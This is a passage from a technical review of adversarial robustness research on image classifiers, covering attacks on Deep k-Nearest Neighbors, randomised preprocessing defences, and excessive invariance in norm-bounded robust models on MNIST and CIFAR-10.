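Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built a stronger attack. They pointed out that an attacker need not match any one image closely, because it is enough for most of the neighbours to come from the wrong class. The obstacle is that a training image either counts as a neighbour or does not, so small changes to the input usually leave the count unchanged and there is no gradient to follow. They replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve:

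minimise over δ: Σᵢ Σ_λ σ(‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(x + δ)‖₂ − η_λ)

Here f_λ is the representation at layer λ, and the xᵢ are the 75 training images from the target class whose first-layer representations are closest to that of x. η_λ is a typical distance to the 75th neighbour. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as an image moves beyond that distance, so lowering the sum brings target-class images into the neighbourhood at every layer.

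Sitawarin and Wagner tested both attacks on their own MNIST version of the defence, which was 98.83% accurate on unaltered digits with an average credibility of 0.66. The last two columns describe the successful adversarial examples:

| Attack | Accuracy | Average l-2 size | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide image, l-infinity limit 0.2 | 88.9% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Gradient-based, l-infinity limit 0.2 | 17.4% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
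| Guide image, l-2 size about 3.4 | 50.0% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Gradient-based, l-2 size about 3.4 | 0.6% | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Gradient-based, smallest l-2 change sought | 0.0% | 2.16 | 0.05 |

The new attack succeeded on all digits at an l-infinity limit of 0.3, where the guide-image attack had originally succeeded on a fifth of them.

Papernot and McDaniel's reply holds for some of these images. The l-2 attacks often changed strokes that matter, such as by closing the top of a 4 so that it resembled a 9, although most such changes were subtle. The l-infinity attack usually spread faint changes over the whole image and left the digit recognisable. An attacker can therefore defeat the method without changing what the image means. Both pairs of researchers judged the images themselves, so nobody knows what share human labellers would have relabelled.

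Rejecting predictions with low credibility gave only partial protection. A threshold of 0.1 would have cut accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.15% and still let through 28% of the adversarial examples at a limit of 0.2, and 43% at 0.3. Sitawarin and Wagner had not tried to raise credibility, and a later attack achieved much higher values. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to imitate the mix of labels among the neighbours, then used its gradients to craft adversarial examples. They cut MNIST accuracy to about 6% with an average l-2 change of 1.49. When they allowed changes of about 3.0, average credibility rose to 0.46.

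### Changing what counts as a neighbour

The defence depends on how a network arranges images in its layers, and ordinary training does nothing to make that arrangement suitable. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, adjusted it directly. For a batch of b images with representations xᵢ and labels yᵢ, their loss is:

ℓ = −(1/b) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − x_k‖²/T) ]

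The fraction is the probability that a randomly picked neighbour of an image belongs to the same class as that image, with closer images more likely to be picked. The temperature T controls how much distant images count. The loss is low when the classes form separate clusters and high when they mix.

Frosst and colleagues maximised the soft nearest neighbour loss in the hidden layers, which mixes the classes rather than separating them, while still training the final layer to classify correctly. They argued that if each class forms its own tight cluster, a network may behave unpredictably on an image that belongs in none of them. When classes mix, the layers have to group images by features that several classes share, and an unfamiliar image tends to lie apart from the others, with fewer neighbours than usual from its predicted class. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 98.82% to 99.16%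 on MNIST and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. Credibility also followed accuracy more closely under FGSM and the basic iterative method. Frosst and colleagues did not claim robustness, and neither attack tries to change an image's neighbours.

Later evidence on mixing is less clear. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) searched for neighbours at a single layer and used them in place of the network's final layer. They tried the soft nearest neighbour loss both to mix classes and to separate them, and reported that separating them worked best. This setting gave the highest accuracy of their MNIST models, 99.4%, but the lowest robustness among those that used neighbours. The average l-2 change needed to fool it was 1.71, compared with 2.11 for a network with ordinary training.

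The single-layer search itself seemed to help. Without it, fooling the ordinary network took an average change of only 1.47. With adversarial training, the search raised the average much less, from 2.91 to 3.04. The first comparison may overstate the defence's benefit, because Sitawarin and Wagner used the Carlini-Wagner attack on networks without the neighbour search and their own approximate attack on those with it. Their attack worked poorly on one adversarially trained model, where a slower method that needs no gradients found much smaller changes.

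Recent work uses neighbours mainly to judge uncertainty. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) applies Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to a model that chooses which radio beam a base station should aim at a phone. In simulations, using credibility scores made the detection of outlying signal readings up to 8.5 times more robust than using the model's ordinary probabilities. Feng and colleagues describe Deep k-Nearest Neighbors as an earlier conformal method based on neighbours' labels, and they replace its fixed measure of distance with one learned for each task. Their method produces short lists of plausible labels for ordinary images and does not address attackers.

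### Random changes to the input

Another defence alters each image at random before it reaches the network, so that an attacker cannot know the exact input. One example is random resizing and padding, which came second in the NIPS 2017 competition. The standard attack on such defences averages the gradient over many random draws at each step. Gao, Shumailov, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that this averaging was mostly unnecessary. They attacked five published defences without it and succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Breaking random resizing and padding took 200 gradient calculations, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack. Each step of an iterative attack uses a new random draw, so the steps together already average out a small amount of randomness.

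Some designers responded by adding more randomness. One defence, BaRT, applies a large set of image transformations in random order. Its designers tested it with attacks that used approximate gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) showed that these gradients were ineffective, so the tests had overstated BaRT's robustness.

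Gao and colleagues identified a more general problem. Heavy random changes make a network less accurate, so designers usually retrain it on randomly altered images. This teaches the network to ignore the alterations. If t_θ is the random change and F the classifier, complete success would mean:

F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ and x

The classifier is then invariant to the randomness, so it makes the same predictions as it would without the defence. An attacker who fools F therefore also fools the defended model.

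They proved that this trade-off exists in a simple task with one-number inputs. The inputs follow a bell curve of variance 1 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the best classifier checks whether the number is positive. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ². Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. For an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5, and with σ = 1, their formulas give:

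| Stage | Correct before attack | Share of those still correct after attack | Correct after attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which rises when the defence is added and falls back as accuracy recovers. The last column gives robust accuracy as ordinarily defined, which the defence never improves. The defence makes the classifier wrong on many inputs near the boundary, so the attacker has fewer correct answers to overturn.

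The proof covers only this task, but experiments on photographs showed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Retraining the network raised its accuracy above 90%, and the success rate of attacks rose to nearly 100%. When they used random noise instead of the transformations, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class were almost impossible at high noise levels before retraining and much more effective afterwards.

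The lab's summary of the work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), notes that randomness still hinders attackers who lack the model's weights and can make only a few queries, because the noise disrupts their search. It also makes an exception for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the vote to prove that no change within a certain l-2 distance can alter the result.

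## 2019 to 2026: When robust models ignore changes that matter

Papernot and McDaniel suspected that some of the altered images that fooled Deep k-Nearest Neighbors no longer belonged to their original class. Papernot then co-wrote a 2019 workshop paper and a 2020 conference paper on how often small changes alter the true label and how robust models respond when this happens.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, described an MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before passing the image to a neural network. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely affects the rounded image, and the classifier is highly robust by the l-infinity measure. But an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.4 to a 1 until a person reads it as a 4. Rounding turns the grey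 strokes back to black, so the classifier still labels the image a 1.

### Two opposite errors

Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge had introduced invariance adversarial examples in an earlier paper of 2019. They allowed changes of any size and required the values at an inner layer of the network to stay the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, limited the size of the change and considered only the final prediction. If f is the classifier, O the oracle and x an image that f labels correctly, their two kinds of adversarial example x* are:

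Sensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, on the assumption that O(x*) = O(x)

Invariance: f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

An invariance example must also belong to some recognisable class, so an 8 blurred into a smudge does not count. Without a bound on the size of the change, the attack would be trivial, because any ordinary 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an invariance example for every 8 in the dataset.

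A classifier that gives every input the same answer has no sensitivity examples, but it is useless because it ignores changes that alter the true label. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that a nearly perfect classifier can also ignore such changes. Their artificial task has two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, and it is still almost 100% accurate on test data. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the 10 ignored coordinates, which changes the true label but not the prediction. The attacker can also change the prediction for a point on the outer sphere, while keeping it on that sphere, by shrinking the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarging the ones it ignores. Each attack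 fails on the other sphere, so a tester who ran only one would miss the errors that the other finds.

### Redrawing a digit within the norm bound

To test real classifiers, the researchers needed small changes that turn one digit into another. Their l-0 attack, which limits the number of altered pixels, works as follows:

1. The attacker takes a test digit, such as an 8, and collects the training digits of every other class.
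2. The attacker rotates, shifts, shears and resizes those digits slightly, and picks the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
3. The attacker marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 and sorts them into clusters.
4. The attacker copies different combinations of clusters onto the 8, and uses a generative model of digits to judge which result is a convincing 3.

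The last two steps halve the number of altered pixels, because many differences between an 8 and a 3 don't affect which digit it is. Successful examples changed a median of 25 pixels out of 784. The l-infinity attack is simpler and moves every pixel of the original towards the aligned digit by at most ε. Neither attack uses the classifier under test, so the researchers could show one set of images to people and then run every model on it.

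Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and counted a digit's label as changed if at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new one.

| Change allowed | How the images were made | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| l-0 | Automated | 55% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
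| l-infinity, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The automated rates come from 100 images per attack, and some are uncertain because the published figures conflict. At the 70% threshold, the text of the 2019 paper gives 48 changed labels for l-0 and 14 for l-infinity at 0.3, but its table gives 55% and 21%. In the 2020 text, the 55 appears again, but alongside 34 unchanged labels and 18 without a consensus, which leaves only 48. The higher figures may include every image whose most common label changed. Even the lower figures show that standard MNIST bounds allow an attacker to change what a digit is.

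### How robust models responded

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the automated images whose labels had changed. The percentages show how often each model agreed with the new human label:

| Model | l-0 | l-infinity, 0.3 | l-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS, which fits a model to each digit class | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, which also rounds pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |
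| l-0 defence based on a Fourier transform | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| PGD training, l-infinity bound 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, l-2 bound 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every robust model did worse than the undefended one. The samples are small, with the middle column based on only about 21 images, and the comparison depends heavily on the choice of undefended model. The 2019 paper reported the same l-0 results for all five robust models, but its undefended model agreed with people on only 54% of the l-0 images and none of the l-infinity ones. ABS and l-infinity PGD training did slightly better than that model on the l-0 images.

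Tramèr and colleagues found firmer evidence by training a single network design at different strengths of defence, using l-infinity PGD with bounds from 0 to 0.4. The models agreed with people less often as the bound grew, and even those trained at bounds below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. The models also ignored real changes larger than their training bound, even though they were not robust at that size. For example, a model trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet it ignored real changes of that size more often than an undefended model did.

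Certified robustness did not protect a network against these changes. Zhang and colleagues had certified an MNIST network as at least 87% accurate at ε = 0.4. On all 100 automated images made at that bound, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. A classifier that never changed its answer would score almost the same, because people had relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The fault therefore lies in the bound, which allows changes that alter the digit people see, and it would affect any network certified to keep its answer on these images. The proof is still correct, since it guarantees only that predictions match the original label.

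### Why no single bound works

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a mismatch between distance and meaning. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Pixel norms are not aligned in this sense. In one ImageNet photograph, the researchers replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, an l-2 change of 19. Random noise of the same l-2 size was imperceptible. A network whose label stays the same under every change of that size must give the goldfinch and pineapple images the same label.

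Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image of a different class. If the distance measure is not aligned at that image, some image of the same class lies further away than ε*. A network trained with a bound below ε* can still misclassify that more distant image, which is a sensitivity error. Training with a bound above ε* teaches the network to ignore a real change of class. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs, so a bound that is safe for one image may be too large for another.

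A better distance would solve this, but the 2020 paper proves that building an aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Alignment is a very demanding requirement, since every photograph of a cat must be closer to every other photograph of a cat than to any photograph of a dog. Given an aligned distance and one example of each class, a classifier could label every image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. The proof does not rule out imperfect distances that are still better than pixel norms.

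### A feature that is too robust

It may seem odd that a network can ignore real changes and still do well on test data. Tramèr and colleagues explained this with a task in which z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives these features:

x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

x₃, …, x_{d+2}: independent noise with mean z/√d and variance k

The true label is the sign of x₁. Among all the inputs that people could label, k is large. At k = 100, for example, x₂ matches the label only 50.5% of the time. People who compile datasets discard odd cases and standardise the rest. The model represents this by setting k to 1 + α for datasets, with a small α, which makes the other features much better predictors.

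With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the true label about 99% of the time, so a classifier that uses only x₂ is about 99% accurate, leaving aside occasional labelling errors. No change smaller than 1 can reverse the sign of x₂, so the classifier keeps that accuracy at ε = 0.99. If an input has x₁ = 0.5, lowering x₁ by 0.6, to −0.1, reverses the true label, but the classifier does not use x₁ and gives the same answer. Tramèr and colleagues call x₂ an overly-robust feature.

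Ordinary training on the same data leads to the opposite error. The most accurate classifier gives a little weight to each of the d noisy features, and an attacker can reverse its prediction by shifting each feature by an amount of order 1/√d. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of tiny changes in 2014.

MNIST seems to contain overly-robust features too. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and Tramèr and colleagues note that it withstands changes of 0.4. The test digits were centred and straightened in the same way as the training digits, so test accuracy does not show whether a network relies on such a shortcut.

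The explanation also suggests varying the misleading features during training so that they stop predicting the label. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotated and shifted each digit slightly and then applied PGD. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the l-infinity examples at 0.4. Robust accuracy became harder to achieve as the bound grew, as expected if the test counts only the original label as correct for digits that have become something else. But models trained this way at large bounds still agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

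Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, proposed a different restriction. Before training, a person or another network marks the parts of each image that matter for its label. The attack may alter only the remaining pixels, so the network never learns to ignore changes to the marked parts. Redgrave and Czajka mainly wanted to recover the accuracy on ordinary images that networks lose through adversarial training, and they report doing so while keeping a high degree of robustness. In their human study, they asked participants whether they noticed the alterations, not whether the label had changed, so the study cannot show whether the method reduces excessive invariance.

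### Is the tradeoff fundamental?

A classifier that always agreed with the oracle would change its answer exactly when the true label changed, so it would have neither fault. It would still do badly on the usual test at a large bound. On the 50 hand-made digits at ε = 0.4, for example, it would score at most 12%, because the test counts only the original label as correct and people had changed the true label of 88% of the digits. The tradeoff therefore comes from a training objective whose bound is too large for some images, and does not limit what a classifier could achieve in principle.

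The models trained at bounds below 0.1 also ignored larger changes more than an undefended model did. This is a separate problem, because few digits change class under such small alterations, so the training objective hardly conflicts with the true labels. The theory does not show that this is unavoidable. It was observed in the features that networks learned from MNIST, and other data or training methods might avoid it.

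### CIFAR-10 at the usual bound

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they predicted the same tradeoff on other datasets once robust models improved. CIFAR-10 models have since become much more robust. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 73.71% at the same ε, a record at the time, using AutoAttack, a stronger test than the PGD attack used in 2017. The 2024 network was 93.68% accurate on unaltered images, and its training used 500 million images, most of them synthetic.

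Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computation was used. To find out why, three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

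The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. Removing the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Three colleagues are a small and unrepresentative panel, but the result suggests that the standard bound is too large for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, at least when the attack targets a robust network.

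These are not invariance adversarial examples, which would be found among altered images on which the network keeps its original label. AutoAttack does not search for those. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the network gave the same wrong answer. The attack had turned these into convincing pictures of another class, and the network changed its answer as a person would, but the usual score counts this as a failure. The study therefore confirms that the usual measure can penalise correct answers on natural images, but it does not show that robust CIFAR-10 networks are too invariant at this bound.

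### Changes far beyond the bound

Several researchers have searched for excessive invariance directly, using much larger changes. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from one ImageNet photograph, such as one of a goose, and moved it step by step towards another, such as one of a dog. At each step they removed the part of the change that would affect the network's confidence in "goose", then made a small correction to restore any lost confidence. The final image looked almost exactly like the dog photograph, but the network still labelled it a goose with high confidence. The method worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. However, the result also resembles a familiar sensitivity example, because the final image differs from the dog photograph by a change that people barely notice, yet the network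 labels it a goose.

To compare how far the invariance extends in different models, Balasubramanian and colleagues blended each starting photograph with two of the final images in varying proportions. Average confidence in the original class was 0.83 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.56 for a normally trained one. For DeiT-S, another architecture, adversarial training lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59, though the adversarially trained model was also less confident about the starting photographs. The blends lie far outside the 4/255 bound used in adversarial training, and many have no obvious correct label.

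In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 images as much as possible while keeping the network's answer correct. In a pilot with five participants, human accuracy fell from 85% on unaltered images to 8% at an l-2 distance of 16, while the network's accuracy stayed at 100%. That distance is about nine times the largest l-2 change that a bound of 8/255 permits. Participants chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the most heavily altered images, so most of these fall outside the 2020 definition, which requires a new recognisable class. Adversarial training did not help, but the experiment could not have shown that it made the network more vulnerable, because the attack already succeeded every time on the undefended network.

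Other measurements suggest that adversarial training reduces some kinds of invariance. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the number of independent directions in which images vary when a network assigns them all to one class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the figure fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Part of the fall may come from the fixed 90% threshold, since robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly. The measure also covers images that started as random noise, so it does not show what happens close to a real photograph.

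The effect may depend on the layer too. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that changed a network's representation at a chosen layer as much as possible while keeping the response of one output unit nearly constant. They asked 25 people to classify these images. Those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were generally easier to recognise than those from an ordinary one. The gap narrowed when the search targeted deep layers, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. Adversarial training seems to bring a network's treatment of pixels closer to human vision, but has less of this effect on the more abstract features of its later layers.

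### The case for keeping norm bounds

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues conclude that research on norm-bounded attacks still deserves the effort. They treat resistance to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses and a foundation for resisting other kinds of attack. They also argue that nobody can formally define semantic similarity, which agrees with the 2020 lemma. Tramèr and colleagues took that difficulty as a reason to doubt norm-bounded training, but Mangal and colleagues take it as a reason to keep a measure that researchers can at least compute.

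Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in theory if differently labelled samples in the data are far enough apart. This is compatible with the invariance results because the condition concerns only images drawn from the dataset's own distribution. MNIST digits of different classes are far enough apart for a network to be accurate and certified at ε = 0.4, but the altered digits that people relabelled lie between those samples, where a dataset may have no examples. A certificate at a small bound still rules out the errors that attackers can cause with faint changes. However, how small the bound must be depends on human judgements of the altered images, which the certificate does not include.
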